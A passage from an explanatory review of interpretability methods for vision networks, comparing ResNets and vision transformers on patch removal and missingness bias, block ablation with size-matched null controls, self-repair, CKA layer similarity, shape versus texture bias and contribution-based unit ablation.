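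A 3 by 3 filter needs nine values at every position, so a convolutional network cannot process an image with a hole in it. A researcher has to fill the hole with black, grey, noise, a blurred copy or, as in some patching experiments, plausible scenery from a generative model. A ViT can process an image with a hole, because it takes a set of tokens and attention computes a weighted average over however many there are. A researcher can add the position vectors, discard the tokens for an animal's snout and pass on the rest, which still carry their original positions. If the snout had 20% of the class token's attention in the first layer, the other weights grow by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and again sum to one. Setting the snout's tokens to zero has a different effect, because zeroed tokens stay in the average and take up some of the attention.

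Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They trained a ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters and a ViT-S with 22 million on ImageNet, using the same simple random crops and flips. Then they removed more and more 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 validation images, blacking them out for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for the ViT. They removed patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For both networks, they ranked patches by salience using a ResNet-50's saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel affects the output.

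The ResNet changed its predictions quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. With half of the image blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. Black squares scattered over a photograph look somewhat like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. They also measured how close in meaning each changed prediction was to the original. With a quarter of the image black, the ResNet's new predictions were already largely unrelated to the picture. The ViT kept its original prediction much longer, and its predictions stayed spread over the classes. When its prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the old.

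A test closer to practical use checked which other objects each network still detected after the people were removed from 21,634 photographs. The ViT's list of objects changed less than the ResNet's.

The main comparison changes both the architecture and how patches are removed. Another experiment in the same paper at least partly separates the two. A ViT-S with blacked-out pixels showed much less bias than the ResNet, but more than the same ViT with dropped tokens. So dropping tokens explains some of the advantage, and the rest comes from the ViT itself or from its training procedure, which also differed from the ResNet's.

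When Jain and colleagues trained new copies with half of the patches missing, the ResNet became much more stable, while the ViT with dropped tokens behaved about as before. Convolution therefore does not make missingness bias inevitable; a standard ResNet was not trained on images with black squares. But an explanation of the retrained network's predictions may not apply to the original.

This bias can invalidate an explanation method. LIME switches off random regions of an image, 1,000 times in this study, and fits a linear model that scores each region's influence on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours. The top-scoring regions agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They then removed the top-scoring regions to see whether the prediction changed. On the ResNet, random scores did about as well as LIME's.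 On the ViT with dropped tokens, the LIME scores computed for that ViT did best and random scores did badly. If a study finds that LIME gives sensible explanations for a ViT and nonsense for a ResNet, the difference may therefore come from how the pixels were deleted.

Later work shows that a ViT is not immune when researchers do black out pixels. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a ViT that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

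$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \log \frac{p'_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$ and $p'_c$ is the share after masking. If a model labels half of the intact scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. With equal shares it is zero.

Sridhar and colleagues left the model unchanged and learned a linear correction of its output scores, $z \to Wz + b$, to make predictions on masked images match those on the intact ones. On medical data this often reduced the bias more than masking the missing patches in the ViT's attention, which has the same effect as dropping them. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, but that may be too strong. The bias measure only compares class frequencies, so a model that guessed at random with the right frequencies would score a perfect zero. The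 correction is also trained to restore the original answer even when the masked part contained the tumour, when a good removal test should change the answer. And with 1,000 ImageNet classes, $W$ and $b$ would have just over a million parameters, so the method would overfit much more easily than with a handful of diagnoses.

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on token dropping. The method removes each of ViT-B/16's 196 patch tokens in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls, $\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$. It then divides the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average fall for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies mostly on the background. For images that all the models classified correctly, the mean ratio was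 0.54 for a ViT trained on labels, 0.33 for one trained with DINO and 0.61 for one trained as a masked autoencoder (the last two begin training without labels). All three have the same architecture, so a difference of this size between a ResNet and a ViT could easily come from training.

They also compared their ratio with an older test that leaves the tokens in place and adds noise to either the object or the background. On 4,375 images, the two tests agreed about whether the model relied more on the background for 80% of the images with DINO, but only 60% with the ViT trained on labels. Some of the disagreement arises because one test averages over single tokens and the other disturbs a whole region at once. Even so, the result for the ViT trained on labels often depended on which of two reasonable tests was used.

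### Is it the block or the place?

When researchers delete a component and accuracy falls, they usually conclude that the network needed what the component computed. But the deletion also changes the residual stream, and any change of that size at that depth might lower accuracy. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates these two explanations. MambaVision is a hybrid whose first two stages are convolutional. Its last two combine attention with Mamba mixers, which pass information along the sequence of tokens through a running state.

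Mean ablation replaces a mixer's output $x$ with its average $\bar x$, which adds $\Delta = \bar x - x$ to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia's control, which they call a size-matched null, adds the entries of $\Delta$ in shuffled order. If $\Delta$ is (3, 0, −1), the control might be (0, −1, 3). The control has the same magnitude as $\Delta$ and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the mixer computed. The accuracy under the null minus the accuracy under the real ablation is the content effect, the part of the accuracy loss that depends on what they removed. They averaged over ten shuffles for each block and used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

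In the smallest MambaVision, removing one mixer lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by nearly the same amount. Averaged over the twelve mixers, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Removing the first attention mixer of the third stage did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 1.13 points, but the shuffled changes there lowered it by 1.29. In a standard analysis, this block would have ranked as the most important in the network.

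Kousar and Zia ran the same test on DeiT-Small, an ordinary ViT with 12 layers, and removed only the attention step each time. These are some of the losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attention step removed | Real ablation | Shuffled change of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Layer 2 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| Layer 3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Layer 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Layer 7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
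| Layer 12 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

In layers 2 and 3, the real ablation did clearly more damage than the null, so the content of those attention steps matters. Kousar and Zia found no significant difference in layers 6 through 10. Those layers may still compute something useful, but the damage from deleting one is little evidence of what it computes. Layer 1 is odd, probably partly because of the null itself. If a few coordinates usually hold large values, shuffling moves those values into coordinates that normally hold small ones, which can be unusually destructive. For MambaVision, a second null that kept every number in place but randomly flipped signs gave the same overall result as shuffling.

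MambaVision's content effects are small partly because all its single-block losses are small, averaging 0.34 points compared with 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Relative to these losses, the content effect was about 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T (a transformer whose grid shrinks in stages, like a ResNet's) and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. On this measure, Swin-T is closer to MambaVision, a hybrid, than to DeiT-Small, the other attention-only network. A network with a shrinking grid may behave more like other such networks than like a plain ViT, whether or not it uses attention.

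The choice of replacement also affects the measured effect. Resampling ranked MambaVision's blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, but did more damage for seven of the twelve. This is expected because two random images typically differ by $\sqrt 2$ times as much as one image differs from the average. The average also has to come from suitable images. When Kousar and Zia ran the network on 384-pixel images, they found a content effect of 0.23 points with averages from images of that size, and none with averages from 224-pixel images. In some ViTs, a few tokens with very large values could also distort the average.

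These results weaken the usual interpretation of older block-deletion experiments. Veit and colleagues found that a ResNet loses little when one block is removed, which still holds as a description of robustness. But they had no size-matched control, so differences between blocks could reflect how sensitive the network is at each depth. The same applies to the fourth claim, that early layers matter more than late ones. Kousar and Zia did not ablate MambaVision's convolutional stages, so their work doesn't show how much of the damage in a ResNet comes from losing a block's content. Running the control on ResNet-50 would take little compute, since each shuffle needs only one more pass over the images.

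An ablation that causes a small loss on ordinary photographs may also cause a larger one on other images. The first Mamba mixer had a content effect of 0.08 points on clean images, too small to distinguish from zero. On images with added noise, its real ablation caused a loss 4.1 points larger than the null did.

### When later layers compensate

Blocks can also compensate for one another's removal. When MambaVision's six attention mixers were removed one at a time, the drops in performance added up to about 3 points, but removing all six together lowered performance by 20.6 points. Changes of equal size, shuffled in a way that kept the blocks' changes aligned with one another, lowered it by 7.8 points together. Some of the extra drop therefore comes from making several large changes at once, but most of it depends on what the mixers compute, so the single removals greatly understated what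 these blocks do as a group.

This could happen in two ways. Several blocks might always supply the same evidence, so the others are enough when one is deleted, or a later block might change its output after the deletion and make up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Group ablation cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases deleting one block causes a small loss and deleting many causes a large one.

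The clearest evidence of self-repair comes from language models. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each layer, they measured a direct effect and a total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on its output.

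Part of the reason was that a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. The MLPs near the end, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less once the layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer adds 10 to the score and later layers restore 7 after its deletion, the measured loss is 3, less than a third of the layer's own contribution. McGrath and colleagues mention Morcos and colleagues' experiments as earlier work that needs this caution.

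They also describe a different process, erasure, that produces the same null result. In erasure, a later layer always cancels what an earlier one wrote, so the earlier layer never affects the output and deleting it changes nothing. In self-repair, by contrast, the intact network does use the layer. Researchers cannot tell which of the two happened from the final score after a deletion, so they have to compare the later layers' outputs before and after it.

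Other language models show self-repair. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports it among attention scores in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many single attention heads in Pythia-1B, especially in later layers, though the repair was never complete. Even heads in the last layer showed some, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The likely cause is the final normalisation, which divides by the size of the token's vector, so if a deletion makes the vector smaller, the remaining contributions grow. ViTs also have a final normalisation like this and ResNet-50 does not, so ViTs have one route to self-repair that the ResNet lacks.

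The strength of self-repair in image networks remains uncertain. The mechanism doesn't seem to require language, and the later layers of a CNN also recompute their outputs when an earlier one changes. But self-repair is easier to check in a ViT. If deleting a head has no effect, a researcher can look up what the head had added to the final class token and then see which later terms changed. Contributions can't be tracked this way in most layers of a ResNet. The best available test there is to delete units in groups and compare the loss with the sum of the losses from deleting each unit alone, preferably alongside random changes of the same size.

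## How do the architectures' built-in assumptions change what each layer holds?

To repeat a ResNet-50 ablation on a ViT, a researcher has to choose a layer of the ViT. The two architectures start from different assumptions about images, called inductive biases, and seem to reach similar representations at different depths. Block 8 of 16 in the ResNet may therefore not correspond to layer 6 of 12 in ViT-B/16, even though both are halfway through their networks.

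### What convolution assumes

Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related. After the first three of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks, a position can depend on at most a 35 by 35 pixel region of the image. This region grows with every block, and by the last block it is larger than the image.

Since a filter keeps the same weights everywhere, moving the image also moves the filter's map by the same amount. This property is translation equivariance,

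$$f(Tx) = T f(x),$$

where $T$ is a shift and $f$ is the layer. In ResNet-50 it holds only approximately. The final grid has one position for every 32 pixels, so a shift of five pixels has no exact counterpart there.

A ViT has far fewer built-in assumptions than a convolutional network. It uses the same linear map for every patch and the same MLP for every token, but attention by itself doesn't take the layout of the image into account. Without position vectors, shuffling the patches would leave each patch's final vector and the class token unchanged. The ViT therefore has to learn from data, through the position vectors, which patches are neighbours. It also has to learn that a dog's ear is still an ear when it moves five pixels within a patch, since the move changes the numbers the linear map receives.

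### Comparing layers with CKA

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, studied what these assumptions do to the layers. They could not compare layers unit by unit, since layers differ in width and nothing says which channel belongs with which neuron. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how two layers arrange the same images:

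1. Run $m$ images through both networks and store each layer's activations in a matrix, $X$ or $Y$, with one row per image.
2. For each layer, make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$.
3. Centre both tables, so that every row and column averages zero. Call the results $K'$ and $L'$.
4. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them,

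$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K'^{\,2}_{ij}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L'^{\,2}_{ij}}}.$$

For example, two layers might process four photographs: a dog on grass, a dog on snow, a car on grass and a car on snow. Layer A's only unit is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and layer B's only unit is 1 for grass and −1 for snow. The CKA between these layers is 0. A layer with both units has a CKA of 0.71 with each of them. Reordering a layer's units, rotating its activation space or doubling all its activations leaves CKA unchanged.

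Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare layers in two ResNets and several ViTs, most of them trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. Within a ViT, low and high layers were fairly similar. The ResNets were divided into stages, and their early and late layers were much less similar.

Raghu and colleagues found that the lower half of ResNet-50 resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the two largest ViTs, and its upper half resembled roughly the next third. The final third of the ViT layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layer. They think this is because those layers mainly work on the class token.

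ViT-L/16 has 24 layers, so on these proportions the middle of ResNet-50 corresponds to about layer 6 and its end to about layer 14. Layer 12, halfway through the ViT, corresponds to a point almost 90% of the way through the ResNet. The proportions also vary between ViTs. In the smaller ViT-B/32, about the lowest third matched the lower half of ResNet-50. Comparing ablations across the two families therefore requires measuring the layer match for the specific pair of networks, and an ablation in a ViT's last layers is unlikely to have a ResNet equivalent.

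### Local and global heads

The mismatch is likely due in part to a ViT's ability to combine distant parts of the image from the first layer. To see whether it does, Raghu and colleagues measured how far away each attention head gets its information. They weighted the pixel distance from a token's patch to every other patch by the attention, then averaged over 5,000 images. For example, a head that gives 90% of its attention to a patch 16 pixels away and 10% to one 160 pixels away has a distance of 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 160 = 30.4 pixels.

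In the large ViTs, the lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest layers had only global ones. When trained only on ImageNet, which is far smaller than JFT-300M, the same models did not learn to attend locally in their lowest layers and performed much worse. This suggests that local processing is useful for images in general, and that a large ViT needs a lot of data to learn the locality built into convolution. But ViT-B/32 learned local heads from ImageNet alone, so the amount of data needed probably depends on the size of the model.

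The local heads were also the most like a CNN. When Raghu and colleagues compared groups of first-layer heads with early ResNet layers, CKA similarity fell steadily as the heads' average attention distance grew. They call this an interventional test, but they only chose which heads to include in the comparison and did not overwrite any activations. The test shows that global heads represent images differently from an early ResNet layer, but not whether the ViT depends on those heads. Finding that out would require ablating the local and global heads separately.

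### What the shortcuts preserve

The similarity between a ViT's low and high layers comes largely from its skip connections. For each attention or MLP step, Raghu and colleagues computed the ratio $\lVert z\rVert / \lVert f(z)\rVert$, where $z$ is the vector on the skip connection and $f(z)$ is what the step adds to it. The ratios were much higher in ViT-B/16 than in ResNet-50.

Suppose a token's norm is 10 times that of the step's output, and the output is perpendicular to the token. The cosine similarity between the token before and after the step is then $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995. Under these conditions, neighbouring layers of a ViT would have similar representations whatever the steps computed. A high CKA between two layers is therefore poor evidence that they perform the same computation, though it is evidence that the later layer retains information from the earlier one.

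The ratios also differed between tokens. In the first half of ViT-B/16, the class token passed along the shortcuts with little change while the patch tokens changed a lot. In the second half, the pattern reversed. Ablations at the class token and at the patch tokens may therefore do the most damage at different depths.

Raghu and colleagues tested whether the shortcuts cause the uniformity by training new ViTs in which one block had no shortcuts. The layers before that block had very little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Veit and colleagues had instead deleted a block's contents from their ResNets and kept the shortcut. The two results are also hard to compare because the ViTs could adapt to the missing shortcuts during training. Cutting a shortcut in a trained ViT would probably do much more damage, since the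 later steps would lose most of their usual input.

### How much of the image is in one token?

Researchers often treat a patch token as if it described its patch, which is partly justified. Raghu and colleagues computed the CKA between single tokens in a vision transformer's last block and every patch of the input image. Interior tokens were most similar to their own patch, while edge tokens also resembled other patches along the edge. For ResNet-50, they treated all the channels at one position as a token. In the last block, such a token had similar CKA scores with patches across a wide area of the image.

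Much of this difference came from how each network produces its answer. ResNet-50 averages over all positions, whereas a standard ViT reads the class token. When the researchers trained a ViT that averages its patch tokens, those tokens were much less local. They also trained a linear classifier on each token separately, with ten labelled images per ImageNet class. Late patch tokens from the standard ViT did badly, but a single last-layer token from the averaging ViT did about as well as all of its last-layer tokens together.

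If someone copies the tokens of a dog's head from one photograph into another, halfway through the network, the dog score may rise. In an averaging ViT, this would be weak evidence about the head, because a late token from the lawn may also contain the information that there is a dog. The conclusion would be safer in a standard ViT but still not certain, because a token can resemble its own patch more than any other and still contain a little information from elsewhere, which might be what changed the score. A simple control is to copy the same number of lawn tokens and see whether the dog score also rises.

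The same caution applies to late positions in a ResNet, since each can depend on the whole image. In its early layers, copying one position of a channel moves information about a few dozen pixels at most.

### What similarity scores can miss

CKA has a weakness that could affect all of these comparisons. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show mathematically that two networks can represent exactly the same features and still have a low CKA. Suppose $n$ features, with values $z$, are packed into $m$ neurons, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. The activations are $y = Az$, and the matrix $A$ determines which features share which neurons. For two networks with matrices $A_a$ and $A_b$, and under simple assumptions about the features,

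$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

This formula depends only on how each network packs the features, not on the features themselves. If both networks pack them at random and independently, the expected score is roughly $m/(m+n)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ features in $m = 100$ neurons, that is about 0.09, even though the two networks represent the same features.

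CKA can even rank similarity incorrectly. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly. So the ViT layer with the highest CKA score for a given ResNet layer might not be the one with the most similar features.

The size of the effect in real networks is less clear. Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on the class tokens of pairs of ViTs, including CLIP and DINO models. For most pairs, one model's SAE features were better than its raw activations at predicting the other model's activations. Their theory predicts this, but some improvement was to be expected because they had also trained the SAEs to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's. They tested no CNNs. The theory also assumes superposition, which Cammarata now disputes for InceptionV1.

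The contrast between uniform ViTs and staged ResNets may also be partly due to how each architecture packs features into its coordinates. A ViT's layers all write to the same 768 coordinates, so a feature can keep its direction from one layer to the next. A ResNet changes its number of channels at every stage and has to re-encode its features, which could lower the CKA even if the features stayed the same. Raghu and colleagues' retraining experiment does not settle this, since removing a shortcut also forces a ViT to re-encode its features.

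### Do CNNs use texture and ViTs shape?

CNNs are often said to recognise objects by texture and ViTs by shape. The claim about CNNs goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues proposed that textures matter more than global shapes for CNN object recognition. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the silhouette of a cat with the texture of elephant skin (Quanta Magazine, *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*). People nearly always answered "cat", while four image classifiers tended to answer "elephant".

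The usual measure is shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. A network that answers "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times has a shape bias of 25%.

In 2021, Shikhar Tuli and colleagues compared ViTs with CNNs on such images. The ViTs chose the shape more often than the CNNs did, and their mistakes were somewhat more like people's. Their study is the main source for the second half of the claim.

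But shape bias is only a relative measure. A network that picks the shape three times, the texture once and something else 96 times has a shape bias of 75%, although it hardly recognises anything. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses an absolute measure. Each pair of its images arranges the same pieces into two different objects, and a network gets credit only for recognising both, so texture alone is no help. Of the 86 CNNs, ViTs and hybrids tested, the best were ViTs trained without labels or on images paired with text. Ordinary ViTs trained on labels were not among the best, so attention alone does not seem to be enough for a high score.

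The amount of training data also matters. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested more than 1,000 models on objects with fragmented outlines. Fifty people did well even when little of the outline was left, while most models were barely above chance. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

In the newest large comparison, published in the journal iScience in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested more than 200 networks. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes, some into texture without an outline, and others into a field of many small objects, which keeps the inner details but destroys the overall outline. No network of any kind reproduced the human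 pattern in all conditions, and people did better than the networks whenever only the silhouette was left. Models trained on images with text were more like people overall, but lost this advantage when overall shape was disrupted or tested alone.

In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them, but most networks classified them as things like "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode". These are all ImageNet categories, and Jain and colleagues' ResNet also often predicted "crossword puzzle" when they blacked out parts of photographs. The networks may have a general preference for texture, or the crosses may look like a category they were trained on. dpa-AFX gives no separate results for CNNs and ViTs, so its report is evidence of a shared weakness but doesn't show which type is more affected.

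Some researchers still attribute texture bias to convolution. Kayyam (2026), in the position paper *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that purely feed-forward CNNs will remain biased towards texture whatever data they learn from. The strongest evidence against this comes from the original texture paper, in which Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings. This made texture useless as a clue, and the model's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% with no change in architecture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, also report shape-based vision after changing their models' training to imitate how human sight develops.

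Kayyam may still be right about global shape. A network can classify an image as a cat because of a pointed ear, without using the arrangement of ears, back and tail. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, rearranged animal silhouettes to disrupt their overall configuration while keeping the local pieces of outline intact. People got worse at recognising the animals, but the CNNs did not. Training on repainted photographs might therefore make a CNN rely more on local outlines than on local textures, while it still makes little use of the overall shape.

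It is fair to say that some ViTs are much better than typical CNNs at using the arrangement of an object's parts, and that their training is a large part of the reason. But a ViT may still use fur texture, and a difference between two ablations can't be explained by saying that one network uses texture and the other shape without testing those particular networks.

### Architecture or training?

The same problem affects most comparisons between the families. A typical ViT is newer than a typical ResNet, often larger, and usually trained on more data with a better recipe (the optimiser, training length and image distortions). Raghu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training most of their models on the same data. But ViT-L/16 has about 300 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, so some of the depth mismatch might come from size.

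*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) shows how much the training recipe affects a network's accuracy. It introduces ConvNeXt, a CNN made by changing a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble Swin-T, a transformer of about the same size. The first step, training the unchanged ResNet-50 with a modern recipe, raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Swin-T reached 81.3%, so about half of the original gap came from the training recipe. After further changes, including larger filters and a GELU in place of the ReLU, the network reached about 82% without attention.

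That makes ConvNeXt a better comparison for a ViT than the original ResNet-50. It also suits interventions better because its blocks apply no ReLU after adding their output to the shortcut, so within each stage a researcher can split the result into a sum of contributions, as in a ViT. If an ablation has the same effect in ConvNeXt as in a ViT, but a different effect in ResNet-50, convolution is probably not the cause of the difference. ConvNeXt is only a partial control, because its designers changed many things at once and its grid still shrinks from stage to stage.

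CLIP's matched ResNets and ViTs are another partial control, most useful when compared with ordinary ImageNet models. If CLIP's ResNet behaves like CLIP's ViT, and both differ from a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels, the cause is probably the training. If the two ResNets behave alike and the ViT does not, the cause is more likely the architecture.

Some of the differences between ViTs and convolutional networks may come from cutting the image into patches, or from keeping the same grid through every layer, rather than from attention. Raghu and colleagues looked briefly at MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Its layers resembled those of a ViT more than those of a ResNet.

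## Do ablation findings about neurons and layers hold?

Researchers rarely run the same ablation on a ResNet and a ViT. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It applies a method called CODEC (contribution decomposition) to both ResNet-50 and ViT-B. CODEC differs from the older experiments mainly in how it chooses the units to delete.

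### Choosing units by their contribution

A channel can be very active on photographs of pandas without raising the panda score. Later layers may ignore it, or treat it as evidence for another class. CODEC therefore ranks units by their contribution to the output, which it computes with a technique called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline image, for example a black one, and turns it into the real image in small steps. At every step it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output rises with that activation. The contribution of unit $j$ is the sum of these products,

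$$C_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{k}\,\big(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\big),$$

where $y$ is the score of the class that the network picked and $h_j^{(k)}$ is the unit's activation after step $k$. Melander and colleagues used ten steps.

Suppose there are only two steps. The unit's activation goes from 0 to 2 to 3, and the gradient is 1.5 after the first step and 0 after the second. The contribution is 1.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 3. A common shortcut multiplies the final activation by the final gradient, which gives 3 × 0 = 0 even though the unit helped raise the score in the first step. With integrated gradients in ResNet-50, the contributions of all units in a layer also add up to nearly the difference between the score on the real image and the score on the baseline.

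Melander and colleagues added up the contributions at all positions of a channel, which gave one number per channel for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An autoencoder similar to an SAE then approximated each image's list of contributions $c$ as

$$c \approx D z.$$

Each column of $D$ is a mode, a set of weighted channels. The vector $z$ contains the strength of each mode on that image, and most of its entries are zero. For comparison, the team decomposed the activations in the same way. Neither decomposition used class labels.

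To find the channels for a class such as black widow spiders, they looked for the modes whose strength most closely tracked the presence of that class. Deleting the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the top two modes greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could accurately classify black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, they could stop the network from recognizing a class by deleting fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than activation. The ablations became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. In blocks 12 to 15, deleting the channels of all dog-related modes stopped the network from recognizing dogs in general.

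This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a class relies heavily on a small group of units, and extends it from AlexNet's last convolutional layer to the middle of ResNet-50. The results may look slightly better than they should, because the team fitted the modes and measured the damage on images from the same validation set. Contributions also had an expected advantage over activations, because only contributions are calculated using the class score.

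### The same test on ViT-B

Melander and colleagues looked for modes in three places in each of ViT-B's twelve layers: the 768 coordinates of the residual stream (which they call token features), the 3,072 MLP neurons, and the 768 numbers that the attention heads produce before the layer mixes them. They treated each number as a channel and the tokens as its positions, so they summed over tokens.

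The ablation test was smaller than the one for ResNet-50. It consisted of six trials per layer, each with ten random target classes. For each target class, the test used ten images of that class and ten of another. It deleted between 1% and 99% of the units, starting with those most prominent in the mode, and compared how quickly accuracy fell on the two classes.

Contribution modes worked best in the residual stream. Deleting them hurt the target class more than the other class, and the difference mostly grew with depth. Activation modes did no better than chance through much of the network. In the deeper half they did worse than chance, because deleting a class's most active coordinates hurt other classes more than that class. So some of the coordinates that respond most strongly to pandas seem to lower the panda score.

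Melander and colleagues compare this to inhibitory neurons, which carry information about a visual feature and suppress the response to it. That is possible, but the decomposition may be partly responsible. They kept their ResNet-50 settings for the ViT, and those settings allow only non-negative modes. This loses nothing for ReLU channels, which are never negative, but residual-stream coordinates often are. If a coordinate goes down to −3 on every panda image, for example, a non-negative mode can't represent it. The activation modes may therefore have missed a good part of what identifies a class.

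The effects were weaker in the MLPs. Deleting a whole MLP from one layer lowers performance by only about 10%, so deleting some of its neurons cannot do much damage on average. The effect of contribution modes came close to that limit at layer 10 and disappeared in the last layers. For attention, their effect reached roughly half the limit in the deepest layers. The contributions were also spread over the 12 heads almost as evenly as if the team had assigned the 768 numbers to heads at random.

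The claim that a class relies on a small group of units thus holds in a weaker form. In ViT-B, some groups of units matter more to one class than to others, but deleting them is less effective than in ResNet-50, and choosing them by activation can backfire. Melander and colleagues suspect that summing activations over tokens works poorly in a ViT. Zhou and colleagues removed the ten neurons whose loss hurt a class most, one after another, and nobody seems to have repeated this on a ViT.

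The older claim about selectivity holds up less well. In Zhou and colleagues' networks, a unit's preference for a class predicted the damage to the worst-hit class. In ViT-B's residual stream, the activation modes matched the classes more closely than the contribution modes did, and the match grew closer with depth, but the activation modes predicted ablation damage less well. In the MLPs, the match with classes stayed high into the last layer, where ablation had almost no specific effect. These results are evidence against the claim for groups of units, but it remains untested for single MLP neurons.

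### The route from a neuron to CLIP's output

MLP neurons are the closest match to convolutional channels, but deleting a single one from CLIP reveals very little. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) explains why, using CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has twelve layers, like ViT-B/16, but larger patches.

A neuron in CLIP can affect the output directly by adding to the class token, whose final value becomes the image vector. But the direct contributions of CLIP's MLPs are nearly the same for every image, so they carry little information about any particular one. Most of the direct contributions that vary come from the attention steps in the last few layers.

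Ordinary mean ablation also shows little effect from a single neuron, even though it includes indirect effects, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the loss of one.

Gandelsman and colleagues therefore follow one particular route. The neuron writes to the patch tokens, later attention heads carry what it wrote to the class token, and from there it goes straight to the output. They call this the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron $n$ and image $I$ it is

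$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i\, a_i^{h}\,\big(P\,W^{h} w_n\big),$$

where $h$ runs over all heads in later layers and $i$ over all tokens. The neuron's activation at token $i$ is $p_i$, and $a_i^h$ is the share of the class token's attention that head $h$ gives to that token. The part in brackets is a fixed vector. It consists of the neuron's output weights $w_n$ after the head's own linear map $W^h$ and CLIP's final projection $P$.

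Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on a patch that shows a boat and 1 on a patch of water. A later head gives the boat patch 0.3 of its attention and the water patch 0.1. Through this head, the neuron adds 4 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.3 times the fixed vector to the output. Summing these contributions over every later head gives the full second-order effect.

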